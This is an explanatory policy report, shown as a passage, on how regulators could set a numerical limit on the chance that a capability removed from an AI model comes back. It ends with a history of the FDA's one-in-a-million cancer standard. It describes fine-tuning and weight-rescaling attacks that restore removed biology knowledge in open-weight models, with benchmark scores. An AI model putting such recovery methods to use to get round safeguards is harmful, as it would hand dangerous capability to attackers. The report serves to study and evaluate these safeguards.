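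Ratings in words are hard to compare over time. In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rates separate claims with terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". It also raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that models act on harmful goals of their own, from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A reader cannot tell whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. Outside reviewers can still dispute the reasoning. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that the February report did not adequately support a "very low" rating for the risk from automated research. But because Anthropic had no set limit, METR could not have shown that the risk exceeded it.

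Anthropic also distinguishes marginal risk, the risk its models add to that from other developers' models, from absolute risk, the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Which measure a company uses affects how it judges the return of a removed capability. If people can already download an equally capable model that still has its knowledge of biology, restoring that knowledge to a second model adds almost nothing to marginal risk, however easy it is to restore. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk against their competitors could all weaken their standards.

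### Partial exceptions

Some texts set a measurable standard for safeguards. Anthropic promises to keep its filters at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen conversations for help with weapons. For models with more dangerous abilities, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4, a level defined by the RAND Corporation. An inspector could check both standards, but neither determines how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place.

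Until October 2024, Anthropic's testing policy also contained numbers. It called for testers to spend 1 per cent of a model's training compute on drawing out its abilities, and for a sixfold buffer before a model reached a dangerous threshold. One per cent would have been a generous budget for retraining, since the retraining runs by O'Brien and colleagues each used about one-eighteenth of that share. Anthropic dropped both figures, saying that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation was too immature to set the size of a buffer.

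*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a 2025 proposal from the research organisation FAR.AI, mainly recommends that companies report both how capable a model is before safeguards and how it behaves after them. As an illustration, it sets one threshold at 60 per cent accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions and another at 20 per cent compliance with dangerous requests based on those questions. GPT-4o failed because it exceeded both, scoring 70 to 75 per cent on the questions and complying with half of the requests. OpenAI's o1 showed similar knowledge but complied with fewer than 15 per cent of the requests, and the researchers judged it apparently safe to offer from the company's own servers. They call both thresholds arbitrary, and a 20 per cent limit is also high if an attacker can keep asking.

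### Paired indicators

Stelling and colleagues graded company frameworks using a similarly structured scheme that Siméon Campos and others adapted in 2025 from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company first states its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then pairs key risk indicators, which measure how dangerous a model has become, with key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. If a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the paired control indicator must reach a matching threshold, and if it cannot, the company pauses. The company must justify each pair by working through how the harm could occur and showing that the required safeguards would keep the residual risk below its tolerance.

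For a removed capability, a company might set two thresholds, such as a WMDP biology score above 60 per cent before removal and a cost of at least $1 million to recover the capability afterwards. Setting these thresholds is much easier than explaining why the cost should be $1 million and not $10,000, which depends on who would pay it and what they would do next.

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues published grades for twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance. This also undermines the pairs, because a company that has not said how much risk it accepts cannot show that its safeguards keep the risk below that amount. The part of the assessment that covers both tolerances and pairs had a median of 17 per cent. A company that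 copied the best practices among the twelve would have scored 39 per cent on that part and 75 per cent on governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed.

These scores are low relative to one demanding ideal. Campos led the design of the scheme and was also one of the graders, who assessed whether commitments exist, not how good they are. But anyone can verify the main finding by looking in the frameworks for a stated risk tolerance.

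### Arguments for and against a numerical limit

Other industries do set numerical limits on the probability of harm. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation, where a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. For AI, they imagine a company accepting a 0.01 per cent increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by following a model's instructions. They call such a limit a risk threshold, in contrast to a capability threshold, which depends only on what the model can do.

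They give five arguments in favour:

- A company that fixes its limit in advance cannot look at its results and then decide that whatever risk it found is acceptable.
- A limit makes the company act on its estimates.
- It helps the company to spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers.
- It brings private decisions closer to what society would tolerate.
- It does not lock anyone into a particular safeguard too early.

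For example, a rule written in 2024 that required developers to remove dangerous capabilities by unlearning might have committed them to methods that proved easy to undo.

Koessler and colleagues' first argument against risk thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable. This is a serious objection for removed capabilities, because there is no record of past attacks using models with restored capabilities, so their frequency can't be calculated. A numerical limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates, so the motivated reasoning it was supposed to prevent can bias the estimates instead. General-purpose AI has many good and bad uses, which makes it harder to set a single limit.

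Their remaining objection is that whoever picks the number must weigh harms against benefits and the cost of safeguards, all under uncertainty. This is true, but a company that releases a model without picking a number has still chosen to accept some risk. Stelling and colleagues likewise write that companies without an explicit tolerance define one implicitly through their choice of safeguards, and that outsiders have difficulty scrutinising a tolerance set this way.

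Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to go ahead. They think risk thresholds should only inform these decisions, at least until risk estimates improve, and that regulators are the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds. For a removed capability, a company could similarly use a tolerable level of risk to set a required recovery cost. Testers can at least estimate how much recovery would cost, but the company would still have to guess about attackers to decide what cost to require.

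### How a safety case records an accepted risk

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and industries from car-making to healthcare have since adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have drawn on the idea in their frameworks.

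In established practice, engineers identify each hazard, assess its risk and bring that risk under control. They also set an acceptable level of risk and formally document the risks, often in a hazard log. Later readers can then see which residual risks were accepted and why. The record must state a level of risk, but not necessarily as a probability.

Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases follow too little of the established safety-case method. One published example includes the claim that an AI system "poses no risk" of a novel cyberattack. They object that its creators gave evidence for the claim but no argument connecting the two. The wording is also a problem because anyone who claims that there is no risk has no residual risk to record.

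They also object that these safety cases concentrate on the moment of release, when a developer declares a system safe because tests found nothing wrong. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes do not crash. AI safety cases, they say, could include earlier steps such as changes to training that limit a model's knowledge of weapons. A full case for a filtered model would record what the developer removed, what the filter missed and how much retraining it took to bring the capability back. Engineers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date until they take the system out of service, but the developer of an open-weight model can never take it out of service.

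### Where a removed capability fits

Anthropic's policy has no provision on unlearning or data filtering. Its protections against chemical and biological misuse include conversation filters, access controls for trusted users, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and security for the model's weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a similar mix of model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. The EU Code lists training data filtering as an example of a safeguard, alongside refusal training and output filters. It requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. This would cover a removed capability resurfacing, although the Code sets no separate standard for it.

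Removal has one practical advantage over conversation filters, which work only while switched on. The Next Web reports that Anthropic left its biological weapons filters off for eleven months on 133 million chats with contractors. A model that had never learned the dangerous material would have been less useful to a malicious contractor during that time.

Anthropic comes closest to addressing the return of a removed capability in its recommendations for models that could help design new kinds of weapons. It recommends making even well-resourced attackers unlikely to cause a catastrophe with "stolen or modified model weights", which would include a thief who retrains the model. But the defence it recommends is better security, which does not help when the developer has published the model's weights.

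Stelling and colleagues summarise a more useful distinction that safety-case researchers draw between inability and control arguments. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model lacks the dangerous capability. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it. Refusals and output filters can support only a control argument. Removing the capability appears to support an inability argument, but this can be misleading because tampering may bring the capability back.

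Whether a rule applies can depend on whether removal counts as inability or as a safeguard. If it counts as inability, the treated model may never reach the rule's trigger, in which case the company has no safeguards to prove. When removal is treated as a safeguard instead, the untreated model triggers the rule, and the company must show that the removal will last. Suppose a regulator applied the 60 per cent threshold from *Mind the Mitigation Gap* to biology. Llama-3 scored 70 per cent before unlearning, 24 after treatment with a method called ELM, and 71 after tampering, so it would be exempt if tested just after treatment but covered if tested before treatment or after tampering.

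A regulator could require developers to measure a model's dangerous capabilities before applying any safeguard, in line with the US definition of a dual-use model. This works for unlearning, because the developer has the model from before the treatment. With data filtering, no such model exists, so the developer would have to train a second one on the unfiltered text, as O'Brien and colleagues did for their experiment. For the largest models, this would roughly double the cost of training and create the dangerous model the filter was meant to avoid. The regulator could instead have testers retrain the filtered model on the missing material and then measure it. That is far cheaper, but the result depends on how much retraining the rule prescribes.

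## What exactly the probability measures

A rule that a removed capability must have no more than a one in a million chance of resurfacing is ambiguous until it specifies four things: the level of performance that counts as resurfacing, the conditions, the unit (a query, an attempt, a copy, an actor or a whole model) and the period. Without these, two inspectors could apply the rule correctly to the same model and reach opposite verdicts, because one considered a single question from an ordinary user and the other considered everything that anyone will ever do with the published weights. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, makes a similar point about AI risk in general, which it says depends on the data, the computing and the way people deploy the model as well as on the model itself.

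### The level of performance

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, set out what a guarantee against retraining would have to contain. It covers a chosen threshold for the model's error on the attacker's material, a family of attacks and a class of released models, and it has the form

B ≤ the smallest τ(A) over all attacks A in the family

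where τ(A) is the number of weight updates that attack A needs to bring the error down to the threshold, and B is the number of updates that the developer guarantees. If an attacker is satisfied with a worse model than the threshold describes, or uses an attack from outside the family, the guarantee does not apply.

One of their experiments shows that these choices can decide whether a capability counts as having resurfaced. They fine-tuned O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models for 293 updates on WMDP biology questions, then tested both on questions they had held back. The unfiltered model scored 60.0 per cent and the filtered one 45.3. When they repeated the attack on the filtered model after rescaling some of its weights, which leaves its answers unchanged and needs no extra data or training, it scored 54.0 per cent. If a rule sets the threshold for resurfacing at 40 per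 cent, the capability resurfaced in both attacks on the filtered model. At 50 per cent it resurfaced only after the rescaling, and at 58 per cent it did not resurface in either attack.

These scores are averages of three runs, which varied by several points. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance to tampering once an attacker can rescale the weights. Their scores on the held-back questions support a weaker conclusion, since the filtered model still scored six points lower. But part of filtering's advantage in earlier experiments seems to depend on which attacks the testers tried.

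A rule also needs a fixed score as its level, because catching up with an untreated twin means little if the twin was mediocre.

### The conditions

A removed capability can return in three ways, and their probabilities can differ widely. It can resurface in ordinary use, when someone asks the released model a question in the right way. It can return by accident, when a business fine-tunes the model for an innocent purpose. Or someone can deliberately try to recover it. For the same model, the capability might return in one of every 10,000 innocent fine-tuning runs and in nearly every deliberate attempt by someone with $100 and the right data.

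For accidental return, the probability is the share of harmless fine-tuning projects that push the model over the chosen level. The people running these projects don't intend to misuse the model, but they may publish their customised version or build it into a product. Accidental return has been a known problem for open-weight models since at least 2023, when *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* warned that a developer's safeguards might stop working once other companies fine-tuned its model or combined it with other tools.

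For deliberate recovery, the rule has to state the attacker's budget. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) makes this argument about a different attack, in which someone trains a copy of a company's model on that model's answers. It describes an attacker by the number of queries they can send, the number of distinct prompts they have and what they can see of the model's output, and it doesn't count the attacker's own computing. With open weights, the attacker can send practically unlimited queries, and the budget that matters is computing, data and skill.

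### The unit, and the arithmetic of repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If n attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one in a million chance of succeeding, 10,000 attempts give about a 1 per cent chance of at least one success. If each has a one in 10,000 chance, that rises to about 63 per cent. Keeping the overall chance at one in a million across 10,000 attempts would require a chance of about one in ten billion per attempt.

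The same failure rate can look like a tiny risk or a near certainty, depending on whether it is measured per query, per user or across all users. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million on average, and a million people each send it 1,000 queries. The risk is about one in 1,000 per user, but the company should expect about 1,000 dangerous answers in total. Pollution regulators face a similar choice between measuring the risk to one exposed person and the number of cases in a population.

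In practice, p varies between queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a given kind of harmful output, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. A few queries were far more likely to do so than the rest, and the highest probability in a sample rose predictably as the sample grew. The paper used that pattern to forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times more queries than were tested. A small trial can miss all of the high-probability queries, so its average may be a poor value of p to use in the formula.

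### Why open weights break the formula

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. This is wrong for open-weight models because everyone is attacking the same weights. A method that works for one person will probably work for the next, and once someone uploads the restored model, others can use it without attacking the weights themselves.

The table works through 10,000 people who each want the capability and each have a one in 10,000 chance of recovering it.

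| Assumption | Chance that anyone succeeds | Average number who end up with the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts are independent and nobody shares | 63% | 1 |
| The same recipe works for everyone or for no one | 0.01% | 1 |
| Attempts are independent and the first success goes to everyone | 63% | About 6,300 |

If the attempts all succeed or all fail together, the formula greatly overstates the chance that anyone succeeds, but when one does, all 10,000 people gain the capability. Sharing is worse, because a first success is likely and many people then benefit from it. A limit per attempt or per copy doesn't account for these differences. For open weights, it is more useful to set the limit for the model as a whole, on the chance that anyone succeeds and passes that success on.

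When the model runs on a company's own servers, the formula can overstate the risk, because the company may notice a successful attack, close the account and repair the weakness. Later attempts are then less likely to succeed than earlier ones.

### The period

Other industries fix the unit and the period together, as in the limits per flight-hour and per plant-year that Koessler and colleagues cite. A company that hosts its own model can do something similar because it decides when to retire the model, but published weights have no retirement date. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) recommends judging both the model and the ecosystem it enters, though that ecosystem will keep changing as long as people have copies of the weights.

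A risk of 1 per cent a year, if it stays constant, becomes 9.6 per cent over ten years and 39 per cent over fifty. It is unlikely to stay constant, because attackers get better methods and cheaper computing, which raises the risk, while newer models may make the old one less attractive to them. A standard could set an annual limit and require the developer to estimate the risk for a fixed period, for example the first ten years. That would at least stop a developer from meeting the limit by choosing a short period.

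### Deliberate recovery as a curve

The chance that a deliberate attempt succeeds depends so heavily on the attacker's resources that a single number leaves out most of the information. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which covers attacks on language models in general, plots the share of attempts that succeed against the computing power the attacker has used. The same curve can be drawn for a removed capability, with money or training on the horizontal axis. Given the recovery costs measured so far, this curve would stay near zero for the first few dollars and be close to one by a few hundred, at least for an attacker who has the data and knows how to use it.

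Along most of such a curve, the probability is nowhere near one in a million. Someone with $1 will almost certainly fail and someone with $1,000 will almost certainly succeed. The main uncertainty is then about people: how many will try, and with what means. If Aₖ people with budget bₖ try in a given year, and S(b) is the height of the curve at budget b, then

expected successes = A₁·S(b₁) + A₂·S(b₂) + …

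Suppose 1,000 people try to restore the capability with $10 each, 50 with $100 and two with $10,000, and their chances of success are 0, 90 and 100 per cent respectively. On average, 47 of them will succeed. A better removal method that stops everyone with $100 would cut that number to two, a fall of 96 per cent, but the probability that somebody succeeds would still be 100 per cent. The improvement is worth a great deal if those two keep the restored model to themselves, but if either publishes it, the other 1,050 people can get it too and the improvement is worth very little.

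Testers can measure S, but only for the attacks they think of. A better attack moves the curve to the left, as Rosati and colleagues' rescaling did, and so does cheaper computing. If the price of computing halved every two years, a recovery that costs $1 million today would cost about $31,000 in ten years. *Risk Under Pressure* records the cost of reaching a chosen success rate as infinite if no attack reaches it within the budget tested. This is convenient for comparing models, but a regulator should take it to mean only that the cost exceeds that budget.

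A developer also cannot skip the tests by proving how thoroughly it removed the capability. Rosati and colleagues describe a simple mathematical model that contains no information about the target answers but recovers them after one update. Language models may not behave this way, but the example rules out any general proof that complete removal makes recovery slow.

Budgets matter just as much when the danger is an AI agent working by itself. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum thresholds for every AI company. The lowest hacking threshold would require extra safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The paper sets the budget at 100 million tokens because success in earlier tests kept rising with the budget, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every time at 100 million tokens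 might therefore succeed with more.

### From resurfacing to harm

Nobody is hurt by a test score, so a regulator also needs some account of how resurfacing leads to harm. Anterola and colleagues use expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. For each route by which criminals or terrorists might use a model, they multiply the number of attempts a year (N) by the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm done by each success (h). They then subtract the same product for a world without the model and add up the differences:

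added harm = sum over routes of (N₁·P₁·h₁ − N₀·P₀·h₀)

where 1 marks the world with the model and 0 the world without it. This builds on *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which estimates the baseline first, largely from historical rates and case studies.

They multiply the harm that AI enables by a scalar that depends on how the model is released. The scalar equals 1 when anyone can use the model through the company's servers, is lower when the company restricts access, and can exceed 1 for open weights.

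In this model, the return of a removed capability adds harm only if it attracts more attackers, improves their chances of success or makes a successful attack worse. The added harm could therefore be small even if the capability is almost certain to return, or large even if it rarely does.

Anterola and colleagues could put figures into the formula for cyberattacks. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion of harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows. They present these figures as illustrations, because they chose most of the inputs and did not count the benefit of defenders using the same models. They rely only on the conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year,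 which holds for every baseline cost of cybercrime they considered, from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

For biology, they found the evidence too thin to set a minimum numerical threshold for all companies. They break an attack into six stages, from planning to delivery and avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each one. Language models mainly help with the stages that depend on information. If attackers already get through such a stage half the time, perfect help with it can at most double their overall chance of success, and the stages that need materials and laboratory skill remain as hard as before. This makes a model that has regained textbook knowledge somewhat less worrying. However, Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation and biological design tools are lowering the practical barriers too. Multiplying the chances can also understate the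 risk when an attacker has several ways through the same stage.

Nobody can observe any of the three factors. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that N is effectively zero, no one has measured success across a whole attack, and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can estimate the chances at each stage, but there is no record of attacks to check those estimates against. No available test combines coverage of the whole process, validation by several companies, and room for better models to score higher.

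The closest thing to such a test is Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people plan the work. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with help from Opus 4.5, but evaluators judged the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small and were reported without confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise.

Anterola and colleagues instead describe a possible future floor. It would apply when AI multiplies the chance of a successful attack by more than a preset factor, such as two, at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios, with the increase concentrated in the practical stages. A ratio is easier to estimate than a probability when the baseline is unknown. But it leaves out how much harm is at stake, which is why Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms. For example, 5 per cent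 more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5 per cent more from shark attacks.

### Whether only the added risk counts

Subtracting a baseline leaves only the marginal risk, which may be close to zero if other models with the same capability already exist. Interest in this comparison goes back at least to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which found the evidence on misuse incomplete and called for research on the marginal risk of open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still do not make the comparison systematically.

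Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other open and closed models. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the fine-tuned model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its High level for biological risk.

One good reason to count only marginal risk is that a limit that ignored existing models could make a developer spend heavily on removal, and damage useful knowledge, without denying an attacker anything. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call the general approach sensible and note that marginal risk is easier to measure than absolute risk, but they object to using competitors' models as the baseline. For misuse, this works only if attackers know about the riskier model, can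 switch to it easily and gain nothing from using two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold. Companies also lack the information to judge one another's safeguards.

Measuring only the risk a model adds has a more basic problem, which would remain even with perfect information. If two developers each publish a model with an easily restored capability, neither model adds any risk given the other, so both pass. Yet the capability would be unavailable if both developers had removed it properly. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all of them liable.

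The same reasoning can also let risk build up slowly. Suppose a rule allows each release to raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the models already available. After 30 releases, the chance could be three percentage points higher without anyone breaking the rule. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore says that companies or regulators must establish a stable tolerable level of risk before they compare marginal risks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging open-weight releases against earlier ones a slippery slope.

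One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers use the two inconsistently. OpenAI measures how much a model helps with biological weapons compared with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic defines its threshold for new kinds of weapons relative to the best models of 2023. Yet both companies also allow for competitors' actions to affect their own. OpenAI's *Updating our preparedness framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully raise overall risk, and would still keep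 its own protections stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its own contribution is small. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the risk report if a comparison with other developers is a major factor in a decision to go ahead. GovAI prefers this candour to promises that a company would not keep, but worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change of policy as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

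A fixed baseline can make a developer responsible for a danger it could not have reduced on its own. For removed capabilities, though, a moving baseline is worse, because one careless open-weight release would permanently weaken the requirement for every later model of similar ability.

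## How the FDA turned "no residue" into one in a million

One in a million is probably the most widely copied figure for a negligible risk, and it began as a way to apply a law that allowed no risk. In 1958 the US Congress barred food additives that cause cancer. Four years later it made an exception for drugs given to farm animals, provided that an approved test found "no residue" in the meat. As laboratory instruments improved, chemists could detect smaller residues. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eventually decided how much cancer risk it would tolerate, calculated the dose that carried that risk, and required a test sensitive enough to detect that dose.

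### A ban with one exception

Under the 1958 law, a manufacturer has to show that an additive is safe before the FDA can approve it. The Delaney Clause, named after Representative James Delaney, says that no additive counts as safe "if it is found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Congress passed an almost identical clause for colourings in 1960. *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (Merrill, 1988), written by a former chief counsel of the agency, explains that the FDA could use scientific judgment to decide whether a substance caused cancer. If it decided that the substance did, the natural reading of the clause required it to refuse approval, even if the risk to consumers was insignificant.

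For most poisons, toxicologists assumed that doses below some threshold did no harm. They could find a harmless dose in animals, divide it by a safety factor such as 100, and call the result safe for people. Nobody knew how to do this for carcinogens. Rodricks (2019), in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, his memoir of working at the FDA, quotes the National Cancer Institute's evidence to Congress that no one could tell "how much or how little of a carcinogen" would give a person cancer. A biological reason became widely accepted in the 1970s. According to Crump (2018), in *Cancer Risk Assessment and the Biostatistical Revolution of the 1970s*, scientists realised that a mutation in a single cell could start a cancer, so a substance that causes such mutations probably has no threshold.

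The 1962 exception covered drugs like diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that farmers used to make cattle grow faster. Congress allowed them because, with proper use, they pass quickly out of the animal and may leave nothing detectable in the meat, as the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel explains in *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995). The exception applies only if the drug does not harm the animal and "no residue" can "be found" in any edible part of it by government-approved methods. Congress therefore defined "no residue" by a test, but did not decide how good the test had to be.

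### Better instruments, stricter law

Every chemical test has a limit of detection, the smallest concentration it can reliably pick up. A result of "no residue" means only that any residue is below that limit. Rodricks concluded that the limit of detection had become the safety standard in practice, although it had nothing to do with safety. If chemists had a less sensitive test for a potent carcinogen than for a weak one, the law permitted more of the potent carcinogen.

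The standard also became stricter whenever chemists improved their methods. Merrill reports that in 1958 the smallest detectable amount was 50 parts per million, and two decades later chemists could detect parts per trillion. Meat containing the same amount of a drug could pass one year and fail in a later one.

Rodricks had seen this happen with aflatoxins, potent carcinogens that moulds produce on peanuts and other crops. They are contaminants, so the Delaney Clause did not apply, but the FDA had still based its limit on what chemists could detect. The limit was 30 parts per billion at first and 20 by the early 1970s. By 1972 chemists could detect 2 parts per billion, and lowering the limit to match would have condemned a large share of the peanut crop.

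DES became an urgent problem after 1970, when doctors linked it to vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. The FDA ended its use in cattle and sheep with *Diethylstilbestrol; Withdrawal of Approval of New Animal Drug Applications* (1979). The Federal Register notice cites cattle that still had residues in edible tissue 120 days after receiving implants smaller than the permitted size. In some of the animals, part of the implant had not yet dissolved.

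### Working back from a risk to a dose

A method for getting from a tolerated risk to a dose already existed. In 1961 Nathan Mantel and William Bryan of the National Cancer Institute had published a procedure for estimating a "virtually safe" dose of a carcinogen. Animal experiments of ordinary size can't reveal lifetime risks much below one in ten, so Mantel and Bryan fitted a curve to the risks that experiments could measure and extended it downwards to the risks they could not. The curve has the form

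risk at dose d = Φ(a + b · log₁₀ d)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, a comes from the animal results and b sets how fast the risk falls as the dose falls. They did not estimate b from the data. They fixed it at a low value, one unit for each tenfold change in dose, so that the curve would fall slowly and would be unlikely to understate the risk. Then they read off the dose at which the risk was one in 100 million.

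The alternative was to draw a straight line from the lowest measurable risk to zero, so that a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the risk. Rodricks recalls several publications showing that Mantel and Bryan's curve could understate the risk at low doses and that a straight line was a more dependable upper bound. The table shows how far each method would reduce a dose that gives cancer to one animal in ten.

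| Method of extrapolation | Tolerated risk of 1 in 100 million | Tolerated risk of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Mantel and Bryan's curve | About 21,000 times lower | About 3,000 times lower |
| Straight line | 10 million times lower | 100,000 times lower |

How strict a risk limit is depends on the method used to convert it into a dose, as well as on the number. On Mantel and Bryan's curve, accepting a hundred times as much risk raises the permitted dose only about sevenfold. Switching from the curve to the straight line at one in a million cuts the dose by a factor of more than 30. In this example, a limit of one in a million with the straight line is therefore almost five times as strict as a limit of one in 100 million with the curve.

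### From one in 100 million to one in a million

The FDA took up Mantel and Bryan's method in a series of notices on the "sensitivity of the method", its term for how small a residue a company's test had to be able to find. Its first proposal, in July 1973, adopted both their curve and their target of one in 100 million. The agency wrote that experiments could never conclusively demonstrate absolute safety, and it described the resulting exposure level as "arbitrary but conservative".

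In its final rule of February 1977, the FDA changed the tolerated lifetime risk to one in a million. Rodricks credits the number to Peter Barton Hutt, the agency's general counsel, who proposed it after long discussions with Rodricks and other scientists. Rodricks recalls that Hutt paired it with the straight line, but the 1977 rule still used Mantel and Bryan's curve. The National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels* notes that the FDA later switched to a straight line.

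The FDA argued in 1977 that the new level was "of insignificant public health concern", and compared it with the average American's risk of dying in a motor accident, about 1 in 4,000 each year. But the FDA's level was a lifetime risk. If the annual motor accident risk stayed constant for 70 years, the total would be about 1 in 57, roughly 17,500 times the risk the FDA proposed to tolerate.

The FDA gave its fullest explanation two years later, when it proposed the rule again in March 1979. It recalled that many comments had called one in 100 million unnecessarily conservative, and said it had come to see this level as "unduly limiting without substantial compensation in terms of public health". If all of the roughly 225 million Americans then alive had eaten a drug residue at the permitted level throughout their lives, a risk of one in a million would have meant about 225 extra cancers in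 total, or three a year. A risk of one in 100 million would have meant about one every 30 years. The stricter limit would therefore have prevented at most about three cancers a year for each drug, and in practice fewer, since hardly anyone would eat that much of the residue for life.

The FDA also stated a criterion for choosing the number. The tolerated risk should

1. "not significantly increase the human cancer risk", and
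2. within that constraint, "be as high as possible", so that farmers and food companies could use the carcinogenic drugs and additives that Congress had allowed.

Outside suggestions had ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The FDA admitted that choosing between one in a million and one in 10,000 was difficult, and said it had picked the more conservative number to protect health. This is somewhat at odds with the second half of the criterion, because if one in 10,000 might also have been insignificant, the FDA may have set the limit well below the highest permissible risk. On the same assumptions as before, though, one in 10,000 would have meant about 320 extra cancers a year from a single drug, which an agency would understandably hesitate to call insignificant.

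In the notice, the FDA contrasted this approach with the old safety factors, which gave a "safe" dose without requiring anyone to consider how much risk remained. It wrote that for carcinogens it had "squarely to face the level of risk". Rodricks likewise says that choosing a sufficiently low risk was a matter of policy, not science.

### The rule of 1987 and its correction

The FDA's "Sensitivity of the Method" final rule, from December 1987, kept one in a million and used it to define "no residue". Meat met the definition if the amount of carcinogen in people's total diet would stay below the level that gave test animals a lifetime risk of one in a million. The agency reported a clear consensus that risks of about this size were insignificant, and less agreement about higher ones. It also loosened its second criterion slightly, so that the tolerated risk had to be only high enough to permit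 the use of the drugs, rather than "as high as possible". To estimate the one-in-a-million level, it drew a straight line to zero from the dose that might, at the upper end of the statistical uncertainty, give cancer to 1 per cent of the animals, which amounted to dividing that dose by 10,000.

The FDA insisted that this was not a de minimis exemption, and it had good reason to distinguish the two. In 1986 it had approved two colourings, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both caused tumours in animals. It estimated the risk to people at no more than one in 19 billion for the first and one in nine million for the second, and argued that it could disregard risks that small. In October 1987, as Merrill recounts, a federal appeals court overturned both approvals. The clause on colourings had no exception for undetectable amounts, so the FDA could not approve even a colouring with a risk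 of one in 19 billion. The clause on animal drugs gave the FDA some room for interpretation, through the phrase "no residue" and its reference to approved methods.

Under the FDA's 1987 definition, a chemist could find a residue and the agency could still declare that there was none, provided the amount was small enough. In 1995 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the FDA could not describe a residue detected by an approved test as "no residue". The FDA could, however, refuse to approve a drug if no test was sensitive enough to find residues at the level the agency had calculated, and it did not have to replace an approved test whenever a better one appeared.

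The agency deleted the definition with its *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002), after a proposal on which nobody commented. It kept one in a million, but gave the number a different job. The eCFR's *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals*, the government's online text of the rules, shows how the procedure worked as of August 2026:

1. From animal experiments, the FDA calculates the concentration in the whole diet that corresponds to a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million in the test animals. If there are several experiments, it takes the lowest result.
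2. It converts this into a concentration for each edible tissue, allowing for how much of the tissue people eat.
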